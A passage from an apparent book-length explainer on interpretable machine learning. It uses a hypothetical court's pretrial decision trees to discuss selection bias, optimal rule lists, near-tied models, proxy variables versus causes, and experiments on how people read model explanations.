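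In other runs, the two-category variable did matter. At the strongest setting, the outcome occurred in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Strobl and colleagues ranked the variables by Gini importance, which adds up the gains from each variable across a forest, but the ranking did not pick out the one that mattered. The bias also made predictions less accurate. At this setting, forests of CART trees misclassified about 40% of new cases, while forests of corrected trees misclassified 34%. The best possible rate was 30%. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a version of the importance measure without this bias.

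Missing values can also distort the choice. Strobl shows that when a variable is unrelated to the outcome, the expected gain from a fixed two-way split is the impurity divided by the number of cases with a recorded value. In the East and West court, the expected gain for such a variable would be 0.0005 if it were recorded for 1,000 defendants and 0.0048 if it were recorded for 100. Software that computes gains only from recorded values therefore gives a small, unwarranted advantage to fields with many missing values. This could favour an incomplete housing field over the district, which the court records for everyone, so the algorithm's biases do not all favour the district.

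Statisticians have long known about selection bias and have several corrections for it. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004), in *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, point out that pruning, which cuts back an overgrown tree, solves overfitting but leaves a selection bias that seriously affects how people can interpret the tree. Their remedy, which they explain in *party*, the guide to their software, separates two decisions that CART makes together. The algorithm first tests whether each variable is associated with the outcome, by comparing the association with what would arise if the outcomes were shuffled among the cases. It picks the variable with the smallest p-value, the one whose association would be least likely to arise by chance, and only then looks for the best cut in that variable. If no association is strong enough, it stops. A variable with 20 categories no longer benefits from its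 half a million possible cuts, because the test takes the number of categories into account.

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) describes methods that add shuffled copies of the variables to the data to show how large a gain a useless variable can get. In *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning*, Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis (2019) bring three corrected algorithms, CTree, MOB and GUIDE, into a common framework.

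The corrected algorithm would still choose the district in the tree for East and West. The district and the housing field have two categories each, so neither has an unfair advantage, and the district is more strongly associated with missing court. In a sample of 1,000 defendants that matched the proportions exactly, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association, would be 60 for the district and about 27 for the housing field. "Unbiased" here means that useless variables all have the same chance of selection, not that the selected variable is a cause.

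Even experts can easily forget that a variable the algorithm selects may not be a cause. In one example in the *party* guide, a decision tree predicts how many tree pipits, a woodland bird, live in each of 86 forest stands. The algorithm selected canopy cover from nine environmental factors, and stands with less than 40% cover had more birds. Hothorn and colleagues conclude that cutting the canopy while freeing old oaks creates a perfect habitat for the species. They may well be right, but the test that selected canopy cover shows only an association, so the advice to cut needs support from ecological knowledge.

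### Why the best possible rule list can still use the proxy

If greedy search causes some of these problems, an obvious response is to search better. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this with CORELS, the algorithm behind the short list of rules for predicting arrests in Broward County. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

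R = ℓ + λK,

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty that the designer chooses. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including.

CORELS can prove that a rule list is optimal without examining every possible list separately. It builds lists one rule at a time and keeps the best complete list found so far. Adding rules to a partial list can't reduce its length penalty or its errors on the cases it already covers. Once the sum of these two reaches the total for the best complete list, the program can discard every list that begins with the same rules. When it has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that on their datasets CORELS generally found an optimal list in seconds and proved it optimal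 within about ten minutes, and that the lists were at least as accurate out of sample as those from popular greedy methods.

For the East and West court, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. With λ = 0.01, the main candidates are these:

| Rule list | Errors (ℓ) | Length penalty (λK) | Total (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an appearance for everyone | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| One rule that uses only the housing field | 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.410 |
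| If East, predict a missed date | 0.380 | 0.01 | 0.390 |
| If East and the field lists unstable housing, predict a missed date | 0.362 | 0.01 | 0.372 |

The last list is optimal. It predicts the more likely outcome for every combination of district and housing field, so no list that uses these two variables can make fewer errors, and the only shorter list has no rules. Among people recorded as having unstable housing, it predicts that those in East will miss their court date and those in West will appear, so a person's district decides the prediction. If the court deleted the district from the data, the optimal list would predict that everyone will appear.

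A better search helps when the causes are in the data and were missed only because the search was greedy. In the example with three problems, a list with one rule for each pair of problems makes no errors. With λ = 0.01, its total is 0.03, which is lower than the 0.038 for the single rule "if East, predict a missed date", so the list of causes is better. With λ = 0.02, the totals are 0.06 and 0.048, so the district rule is better. A designer who raised the penalty to get a shorter list would have replaced the causes with a proxy, probably without noticing.

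The penalty also limits rules about locations. Angelino and colleagues prove that the cases a rule in an optimal list covers, excluding those covered by earlier rules, must make up at least a share λ of the whole dataset. With λ = 0.01, no rule can single out a district with fewer than 1% of the defendants, which prevents some of the splits that greedy trees make by luck. The limit does not exclude a rule about East, where half the defendants live. The certificate of optimality applies only to R, which consists of errors and length. Angelino and colleagues describe the models from CORELS as "predictive only" and unsuitable for making policy, partly because they are not causal.

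### How simplifying creates a reason to use the group

So far the district has entered the tree because of particular features of the data or the algorithm. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more general result, that simplifying an accurate rule can create a reason to use group membership even when the accurate rule had no use for it. In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them, as a college or a lender might. Each applicant has a list of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D, which may be defined by geography. The model makes these assumptions:

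- The true score f(x) depends only on the features. Two applicants with the same features have the same score, whichever group they belong to.
- Higher scores are relatively more common in group A. If μ(x, A) is the share of the population that has features x and belongs to A, then whenever f(x) > f(x′), the ratio μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) is greater than μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D).
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants do not have the same average score by coincidence.

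A simplification sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. It is *non-trivial* if at least one cell mixes applicants with different true scores, and *group-agnostic* if applicants who differ only in their group always share a cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the average true score of the people admitted "efficiency" and the share of them who come from group D "equity". They prove that splitting the cells of any non-trivial, group-agnostic simplification by group raises efficiency at some admission rates and lowers it at none. It also lowers equity at some rates and raises it at none.

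The proof starts with a single cell that mixes high and low scores. By the second assumption, the members of A in that cell tend to have the high scores and the members of D the low ones, so A's average is above the cell's average and D's is below it. Splitting the cell by group moves its A members up the ranking and its D members down, which raises the average score of those admitted and reduces the share from D. Repeating this for every mixed cell gives the theorem. Without simplification, each cell would contain only people with the same true score, and splitting it by group would not change the ranking.

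The housing example shows how this works. Suppose the court will release half of its defendants before trial and wants as many of them as possible to appear. The true score is the chance of appearing, which is 80% with stable housing and 40% without, and East is the disadvantaged group. (These round numbers do produce some coincidental averages, but tiny changes to them would remove the ties.)

| What the court uses | Whom it releases | Share of those released who appear | Share of those released who live in East |
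|---|---|---|---|
| True housing | People with stable housing | 80% | 20% |
| Nothing | A random half | 60% | 50% |
| District only | Everyone in West | 72% | 0% |

A court that knows everyone's true housing gains nothing by looking at the district. A court that drops housing to keep its rule simple can raise attendance from 60% to 72% by using the district, and then it releases nobody from East, including the fifth of East residents whose housing is stable. The same incentive appears if the court uses the error-prone housing field. Releasing the people whom the field lists as stable gives 68% attendance, with 38% of those released from East, and adding the district again gives 72% and none. (The theorem itself does not cover errors in the records, but the arithmetic goes the same way.)

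Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect their result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after such policies took effect. One main interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records used race to guess at them. This suggests that people, like algorithms, respond to the incentive to use a proxy, although the experiment concerned missing information and not a deliberately readable model.

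The theorem's second assumption requires group A's advantage to grow at every step up in the true score, which is a stronger condition than A having a higher average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which A has the higher average overall, 0.182 against 0.174, but D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature and among those without it. Adding group membership to a model that uses only this feature would help D, the disadvantaged group. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum gain in efficiency, so when the gain is small, a length penalty like the one in CORELS could keep group membership out of the model.

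Their definition of simplicity is in some ways broader than readability. A tree with thousands of branches counts as a simplification if a single branch mixes people with different true scores, although nobody could read it. So does a black box that sorts people by everything in the court's files, if the files leave out housing and the box gives each resulting cell its average. The result is therefore no reason to expect a complex model trained on the same incomplete records to avoid the district. (A separate theorem in the paper concerns a narrower class that includes decision trees, and says that some more complex rule always does better on both efficiency and equity. That rule may use group membership, in this case to help group D.)

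The definition is too narrow in other ways. A linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can be easy to read and still give as many different scores as the true function. Each score also need not equal the true average for the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such formulas, which matters for the points scales that courts use. If a scale ignores the group and its table lists the average outcome observed for each total, then each total is a cell, and the theorem about splitting by group applies if its other assumptions hold. If a formula converts the points into risks instead, the theorem may not apply.

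## Why accuracy cannot tell a proxy from a cause

In the East and West court, the tree split on the district because the housing field was right for only 70% of defendants. Suppose more careful clerks raise that to 80%, with errors still unrelated to district or to who misses court. The field now matches true housing as often as the district does, so it predicts missed court dates equally well. Of the defendants listed as having unstable housing, 52% miss court, as in East, and 28% of the others do, as in West. A tree that splits once, on either the housing field or the district, is therefore right 62% of the time.

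The two trees still give many people different predictions. Each variable matches a defendant's true housing 80% of the time, and among people with the same true housing, mismatches in one variable are independent of mismatches in the other. Both variables match for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of people, and neither matches for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the trees agree for 68% of people and give opposite predictions for the other 32%.

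| Defendants | Share of all defendants | Share who miss court | District tree predicts | Housing tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, listed as unstable | 34% | 58% | Missed date | Missed date |
| East, listed as stable | 16% | 40% | Missed date | Appearance |
| West, listed as unstable | 16% | 40% | Appearance | Missed date |
| West, listed as stable | 34% | 22% | Appearance | Appearance |

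In the two middle rows, each tree is right half the time. The court cannot choose between the trees based on accuracy, but they make different predictions for 320 of every 1,000 defendants.

The software would still print only one tree, because exact ties are rare in real samples. In a sample of 1,000 defendants, one tree would typically make about 14 more correct predictions than the other. The district and the housing field have the same statistical relationship to missed dates, so each would predict better in about half of such samples. Whether a judge reads a rule about neighbourhoods or one about housing would depend on who happened to be in the sample.

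A second split doesn't remove the ambiguity. The most accurate tree that uses both variables predicts a missed date only for East residents whose housing is listed as unstable, and it is right 65.2% of the time. The tree can split on district first or housing first without changing any prediction. But a West resident with stable housing would get the reason "lives in West" from one version and "has stable housing" from the other, and each reason is faithful to the tree that produced it.

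### How many near-tied trees there are

Near-tied models are different models with equal or almost equal accuracy on the same data. Breiman (2001) called their abundance the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people testify to the same facts but tell very different stories. In one of his examples, a linear formula may use only 5 of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1% of the lowest, although they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman found the same problem with decision trees. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases.

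When many models are almost equally accurate, a slight change in the data can make the algorithm switch from one to another, which Breiman called *instability*. Rudin notes that linear models can be just as unstable when their variables are highly correlated, so a court would not avoid the problem by using a points scale.

For two decades nobody could list all the near-tied trees for a realistic dataset. Even with only ten yes-or-no variables and at most four questions on any path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* with an algorithm called TreeFARMS. It scores a tree by its share of errors plus a penalty λ for each end point, much as CORELS scores rule lists. It finds the best possible score and sets a limit slightly above it, such as 10% higher. Then it builds trees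 branch by branch and, like CORELS, drops any unfinished tree that can no longer meet the limit, which leaves the complete near-tied set.

Xin and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on the COMPAS recidivism data, which covered 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no variables. With λ = 0.01 and a limit of 10%, it found about 265,000 near-tied trees in three seconds. With λ = 0.005 and a limit of 15%, there were 10¹². An analyst might ordinarily look for alternatives by refitting CART to random samples of the data. That method found about 45 near-tied trees per second, compared with 87,500 for TreeFARMS.

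The figure of 265,000 overstates the number of distinct accounts of crime, because it counts trees that make the same splits in a different order as separate trees. The 12 variables also describe only sex, age, juvenile record and number of prior offences, so a tree can replace "under 23" with "under 26" and remain much the same. The 10% limit is fairly generous too. If the best score were 0.35, a tree of the same size could make 3.5 more errors per hundred people and still qualify. None of the 12 variables indicates location, so the result shows how common near-ties are, but not how often a tree that uses district nearly ties with one that uses a cause.

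Xin and colleagues tested how much the trees differed in the variables they relied on by swapping each variable's values between people and measuring how much each tree's score worsened. They used a stricter limit of 5% for this test. On the recidivism data, the variables that counted prior offences were very important to some of the trees. On survey data about who would accept a coupon for a bar, by contrast, variables recording how often people went to bars were the most important in every good tree. On a benchmark dataset of 169 cases, near-tied trees began with many different questions, and even the ten best had diverse structures.

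*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that makes such checks easier. It lists the trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, so an analyst can stop after the first hundred. When the researchers deleted the variable "more than three prior offences" from the recidivism data, the best hundred trees became noticeably worse. This variable carries information that the other 11 can't fully supply, so near-ties between trees don't make every variable replaceable.

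The number of near-tied trees also varies a lot between problems. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used TreeFARMS to predict the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, rather than what defendants later did. The near-tied set contained 7 trees for one magistrate and 1,188 for another.

### Why a variable can matter and never appear

Once a tree has used one of two correlated variables, the other has less to add and may never appear, which is called masking. A reader may therefore mistake a masked variable, such as housing, for an irrelevant one.

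In the court with the improved housing field, district and housing each have a Gini gain of 0.0288 at the top of the tree. If the tree splits on district, the gain from housing falls to about 0.0136 within both East and West. If the court told the software to stop splitting when the best gain was below 0.02, the tree would include district but not housing. In another sample, the same instruction could produce a tree with housing but not district. If two columns held the same information, such as a district's name and its code number, the second would have a gain of zero once the tree had split on the first, however important that information was.

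Deleting a variable to see whether accuracy falls can be misleading for the same reason. Without the district, the best one-split tree is still right 62% of the time because it can use the housing field instead, and the reverse is also true. Each variable therefore looks worthless when only that one is deleted, although deleting both would reduce accuracy to 60%.

Adding variables can also change which ones look important. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) examined near-tied models of loan repayment. The share of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance looked clearly important when it was the only variable, but after they added others, the range of its possible importance included zero. An external credit score stayed important to every near-tied model, even with the other recorded variables included.

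### What more data can settle

If the two trees were not exactly tied, more records would show which is more accurate. If the housing field were right 81% of the time, the housing tree would be right 62.4% of the time, slightly more often than the district tree. It would come out ahead in only about 59% of samples of 1,000 records, and the court would need samples of about 80,000 to raise that to 98%. If the field were right 79% of the time, the district tree would be more accurate, and a large enough sample would show this just as reliably. The causes of missed dates are the same in both cases. The extra records would show which column predicts better, and here that depends on how carefully the clerks fill in a form.

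Perfect records would not be enough either. Suppose the court knew everyone's true housing, and consider two explanations of why unstable housing is common in East:

- People whose housing becomes unstable move to East because rooms there are cheap. Moving all East residents to West would leave each person's housing as it was, and 52% of them would still miss court.
- Landlords in East offer only short lets, so living there makes people's housing unstable. If the same people lived in West, only 20% would have unstable housing, and 28% would miss court.

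Both explanations fit the same records, as both orders of events did in the shift-work example, and adding a million more such records would not change that. No tree or accuracy measure computed from these records could show which explanation was true. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) draws the related conclusion that near-ties between models left modellers unable to determine which one had generated their data.

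An experiment could distinguish the two explanations with far fewer people. Suppose a housing programme had 400 applicants from East and a lottery moved half of them to West. Under the first explanation, about 52% of both groups would later miss court. Under the second, about 52% of those who stayed would miss court, compared with about 28% of those who moved. The typical sampling error in that difference is about 5 percentage points, so a 24-point gap would be easy to detect. The lottery is informative because it is an intervention on the district, and the court's ordinary records contain no such intervention.

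Without an experiment, the court needs assumptions from outside the data. If it knew that defendants had lived in East before their housing became unstable, it could reject the first explanation. It would still have to assume that nothing unrecorded, such as a debt, had both brought people to East and destabilised their housing. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) describes methods for inferring a causal diagram from observational or experimental data, and lists hidden common causes, scarce data and reliance on such assumptions among their difficulties. One of these assumptions, "causal sufficiency", is roughly that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables.

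Even when every near-tied tree uses the same variable, that variable may be a proxy, because the trees share the same records and so the same gaps. If the court deleted the housing field, every tree that beat a constant prediction would use the district. Manchanda and colleagues found that about 18% of the magistrates' decisions did not match the prediction of any near-tied tree. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and traced all of them to form errors, missing records from other counties, or details that the database left out. In one case, the defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The researchers warn that a model trained on such cases may attribute the effects of unrecorded facts to the recorded variables.

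Donnelly and colleagues try to allow for missing variables by widening the set of near-tied models. The analyst has to set a limit on how much the unmeasured variables could matter, because it can't be estimated from the data. In their credit example, the best tree was right 71% of the time. Once they allowed for missing variables strong enough to admit trees that were right only 68% of the time, the external credit score might not have mattered at all. This is a useful check on claims of importance, but it measures importance for prediction, so a variable could pass and still be a proxy.

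### Choosing a tree that someone can defend

Breiman responded to instability by averaging many models, which made predictions more stable and often more accurate. It also made the models hard to read, and Breiman graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. Rudin instead sees instability as an advantage, because a large set of models that perform almost equally well lets experts add their own requirements. She also argues that such a set probably contains at least one model that people can read.

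In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that recovers almost all of the near-tied trees in a fraction of the time that exact methods need. A user can then search those trees for one that obeys a causal hypothesis or uses particular variables, without writing every requirement into the algorithm beforehand. The court with the improved field could choose a tree that uses housing instead of the district without losing accuracy, and nobody could defend using the district by saying that accurate prediction required it.

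This is a good reply to the complaint that near-ties make readable models useless, but it doesn't make the chosen model causal. Xin and colleagues, who also want users to have a choice, state that TreeFARMS's models "should not be interpreted as causal". Rudin says that in purely predictive models, such as those for recidivism, a variable's importance does not reflect a causal relationship. She also says that choosing a single best model takes further expert guidance. If the expert is wrong about why people miss court, the list will probably still contain an accurate tree consistent with that mistake.

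Replacing the district tree with the housing tree would also change the prediction for 320 of every 1,000 defendants. The 160 East residents among them would be predicted to appear in court instead of missing their date, and the 160 West residents would be predicted to do the reverse. In both groups, 40% miss court.

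## What people conclude when they read the rules

The court will pick one of two near-tied trees, so a judge will see only that tree's reason for the prediction about Daniel. Researchers have to test people to learn what the judge then believes about missed court dates. Most of their experiments have used formulas, single explanations or rules that imitate another model, so each result needs a separate check before anyone applies it to a tree that readers see in full.

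### Whether people can follow the rules

Studies that use rules have often tested comprehension. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by dropping those who failed the practice questions. Participants used sets of if-then rules to work out which meal or medicine to recommend to an invented alien, to check a recommendation, or to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. They did worst on the questions about changes. Longer rule sets slowed them down by around 10 seconds, and rule sets that introduced new concepts by around 20. Lage and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody could use outside knowledge. This made the measurements cleaner, but it also meant that nobody could come away with a belief about a real cause.

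*Editable XAI* (2026) likewise screens participants by checking that they can read small rule diagrams, with questions such as whether a 40-year-old counts as "old" under a given rule.

In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim compared a decision tree with a rule list. They gave 46 graduate students, all with some background in machine learning or data science, five matched pairs of questions about models of diabetes risk. The students answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger. On one question about the rule list, only 65% were right, compared with 91% on a similar question about the tree. Many students had kept applying later rules after an earlier one had settled the case.

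One question in this test invited a causal reading. Students read that smoking increases the risk of diabetes, then had to say which patients a stop-smoking programme should target "according to the decision tree". To answer, they had to find the branch where the tree splits on smoking. But that split only shows where smoking improves the prediction. Quitting might prevent more diabetes among other patients, and because of masking, smoking could matter just as much in branches that don't include it. So a student could get full marks for reading the tree by treating a predictive split as a guide to intervention.

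### From a prediction to advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts of a case that would change the prediction. Anyone reading the tree can see, for example, that it would have predicted that Daniel would appear if he had lived in another district. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether statements like this change what people believe about the world.

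In their first experiment, 93 participants from the UK and Ireland were asked to advise a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

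Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the prediction question was whether they would expect employees who own one to have higher salaries. The causal question was whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary.

People who had seen the explanations were more willing to recommend a plant than either of the other groups. But they were not clearly more confident that plants go with high pay than people who knew only the prediction. The explanations made no clear difference for a degree or for the sector Tom worked in, probably because most people already saw these as causes of high pay. The overall effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn judged the experiment too small to measure it well.

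They ran it again with 271 people, about half of whom received a note. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Participants read the note at the start and got a reminder before the questions. Without the note, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend the factors. With the note, people who saw explanations recommended the factors about as much as people who had seen only the prediction. Each group had about 45 people, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

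The explanations in this study correctly described how the imagined system made its predictions, but participants mistook them for advice about the world, as a reader of Daniel's tree might. Salary is a familiar subject, and Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much influence where people have weaker beliefs of their own. But they suspect that explanations with several factors, like most paths through a tree, have less influence than the single-factor explanations they used. They measured what people said they would recommend, which may differ from what people would do.

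### Judging a model by the variables it names

Readers may also use the rules to decide whether to trust a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students first looked through 37 variables from the records of about 32,000 defendants and marked those that a model should use or leave out. They most clearly wanted to leave out race and gender, and the variables they most often wanted to use were earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court.

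Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two popular variables. It was right for 83% of new cases. They also built three stand-ins, separate sets of rules that imitated the model's predictions. For the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the stand-ins, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

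| What the students read | Uses race and gender | Uses earlier jail and failures to appear | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First stand-in | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second stand-in | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third stand-in | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With 41 people in four groups, one different answer would move a group's figure by about 10 percentage points. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 10% and 70% is harder to explain that way. The students' written reasons fit the same pattern, since they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The remaining six students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, and only one of them trusted it.

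All the students in the main test had been told that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A warning did work for Tešić and Hahn, but theirs warned people against the same belief that they went on to measure. The law students would have had to infer from "correlational" that a model might use race even though the rules in front of them did not mention it.

A short proof shows that a stand-in can imitate a model perfectly while naming the wrong variable. Suppose each case has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and follow a bell curve around zero. Readers approve of x₁ and object to x₂. The outcome occurs whenever x₂ is at least 0.

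1. The model predicts the outcome when x₂ ≥ 0, so it is never wrong.
2. The stand-in predicts the outcome when x₁ ≥ 0.
3. Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, x₁ ≥ 0 exactly when x₂ ≥ 0, and the probability that the two predictions differ is 0.

The variables x₁ and x₂ have the same value in every case in the data, so we can't tell from the predictions which one the model uses. The stand-in's predictions match the model's in all these cases, which Lakkaraju and Bastani call perfect "fidelity". This agreement does not make the stand-in a faithful explanation, because if someone changed x₂ and left x₁ alone, the model's prediction could change while the stand-in's stayed the same.

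The correlation does not have to be perfect. A second theorem says that a model which readers would reject has a misleading stand-in whenever

d + 2r + a ≤ t.

Here d is how often the best unrestricted stand-in disagrees with the model, and r is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that readers would accept. The effect of leaving out the objectionable variables is included in r. The extra disagreement when a stand-in for this substitute must also be acceptable is a, and t is the most disagreement that readers will tolerate. If d and r are both 1% and a is 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so readers who tolerate 5% can be misled.

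Someone who reads a tree directly cannot be deceived this way, because there is no stand-in for the model. The "black box" in the experiment was actually a readable set of rules, and about nine in ten of the students who saw those rules did not trust it. This is good evidence that readable models expose variables people already object to.

The proof still applies to a tree in another way. If x₂ is the real cause of the outcome and x₁ is a proxy that always has the same value as x₂, a tree that splits on x₁ is never wrong. The students' way of judging would not expose the proxy. People who approve a model because they see no objectionable variable in it might also approve a tree that uses postcodes as a substitute for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test whether people who read such a tree directly would notice the proxy.

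### When a reader sees the proxy but not what it stands for

A study of loan decisions, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to that test. The researchers analysed answers from 350 people in the US who acted as loan reviewers. They took real records from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. For some participants, the model used gender and the applicant's profile listed it. For the others, the applicant's university replaced gender in both the model and the profile, and some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers chose universities with similar rankings and assigned them according to gender, so in these data a university could predict late repayment only as a proxy for gender.

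The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each fact pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. Everyone judged ten applicants, received information about the model's bias, and judged ten more. In each round, the model approved two of the five women and three of the five men, a ratio of 0.67. ("Approved" here means predicted to repay on time.)

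| Change | Effect when gender was listed | Effect when university was listed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding the charts** | | |
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women approved by participants | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Ratio of women's approval rate to men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| **Disclosing the bias to people with charts** | | |
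| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.66 |
| Women approved by participants | +8 percentage points | +10 percentage points |
| Ratio of women's approval rate to men's | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.16 |

(In the university column, the disclosure also showed which colleges were associated with women.)

The charts helped participants notice the bias when it came through gender but not when it came through university. In both cases, the charts also made participants' own decisions less fair, even when participants had noticed that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions.

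Some of the written comments support this. One participant who saw an applicant from a women's college wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". The participant had made up a causal explanation to fit a proxy, and it was false in these data. Another participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether this had biased the prediction. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

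When participants learned which colleges were associated with women, those with charts rated the model as less fair and approved more women, but their accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. People without charts also rated the model as less fair after the same disclosure, but their decisions did not clearly change. Having both charts and disclosure was not clearly better than having neither. The ratio of approval rates was only 0.03 higher, which could be chance, so the disclosure mainly undid the harm from the charts.

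Everyone received some disclosure between the two rounds, so the study had no group that only practiced. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole change, since the people without charts practiced just as much. The participants were also not loan officers, and a tree would show the university in a yes-or-no question instead of a bar. But a reader would still need to know the college to infer anything about gender from "Did the applicant attend Bryn Mawr?"

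### When a visible rule makes a mistake

Readers who cannot recognise a proxy might still notice when it produces a bad prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula with two or eight variables. Only some participants could see the formula, but everyone received the same predictions.

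People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at working out what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the formula predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

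The number of bathrooms is probably partly a proxy here, because large, expensive apartments tend to have several. That does not mean a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. The participants could see this figure and still accepted too much of its effect on the price.

The exception was the third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before they knew there would be a model. In the fourth, the gap returned, but it essentially disappeared among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. A short tree has fewer numbers to distract people, but the researchers list trees and rule lists among the models that still need testing.

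The readable formula also helped the researchers design the three-bathroom apartment, because they could use it to work out where the model would fail. This would have been harder with a black box. The participants had the same information, but they were trying to price apartments, while the researchers were looking for a mistake.

Extra information can also build trust in a simple but bad rule. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), a model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 83 participants each saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions, but nobody saw the rule. One group also received statistics about the model's accuracy,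 and another received those statistics along with charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. This extra information was correct but didn't reveal how the model worked.

The people with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the people with the least information did. Nobody worked out the full rule. The two groups with extra information rated the model as fairer on one of the four fairness questions, which concerned race. The other three showed no clear difference.

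If the participants had been able to read the rule, many would presumably have rejected it, as the law students rejected the bail model. The finding matters for a tree because a judge reads it alongside a case file containing many facts that the tree doesn't use. The judge can check which facts it uses by looking at the tree, but someone who sees only the file and the prediction may assume that the tree used every fact in the file.

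### When experts caught the proxy

The pneumonia project is the standard example of people finding a model's flaw by reading it. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma could read the asthma rule and see why it was dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, the project also had a more accurate neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others nobody had noticed, and they had no way to check. This account was written about twenty years later and covers only one project, so it cannot show how often readers miss such rules.

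Bastani and colleagues describe a similar discovery in more detail. They trained a random forest to predict diabetes from 382 variables in the medical records of 578 patients, then built a decision tree that imitated it. Three physicians found the approach reasonable when the researchers explained the project, the data and the variables, but began to have doubts when they saw the tree.

For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a high risk of diabetes by default. But it predicted a low risk for those who also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, blood in the urine or a prescription for arthritis. This surprised the physicians, who knew of no reason why any of these should protect against diabetes. If anything, nail infections are more common in people with diabetes.

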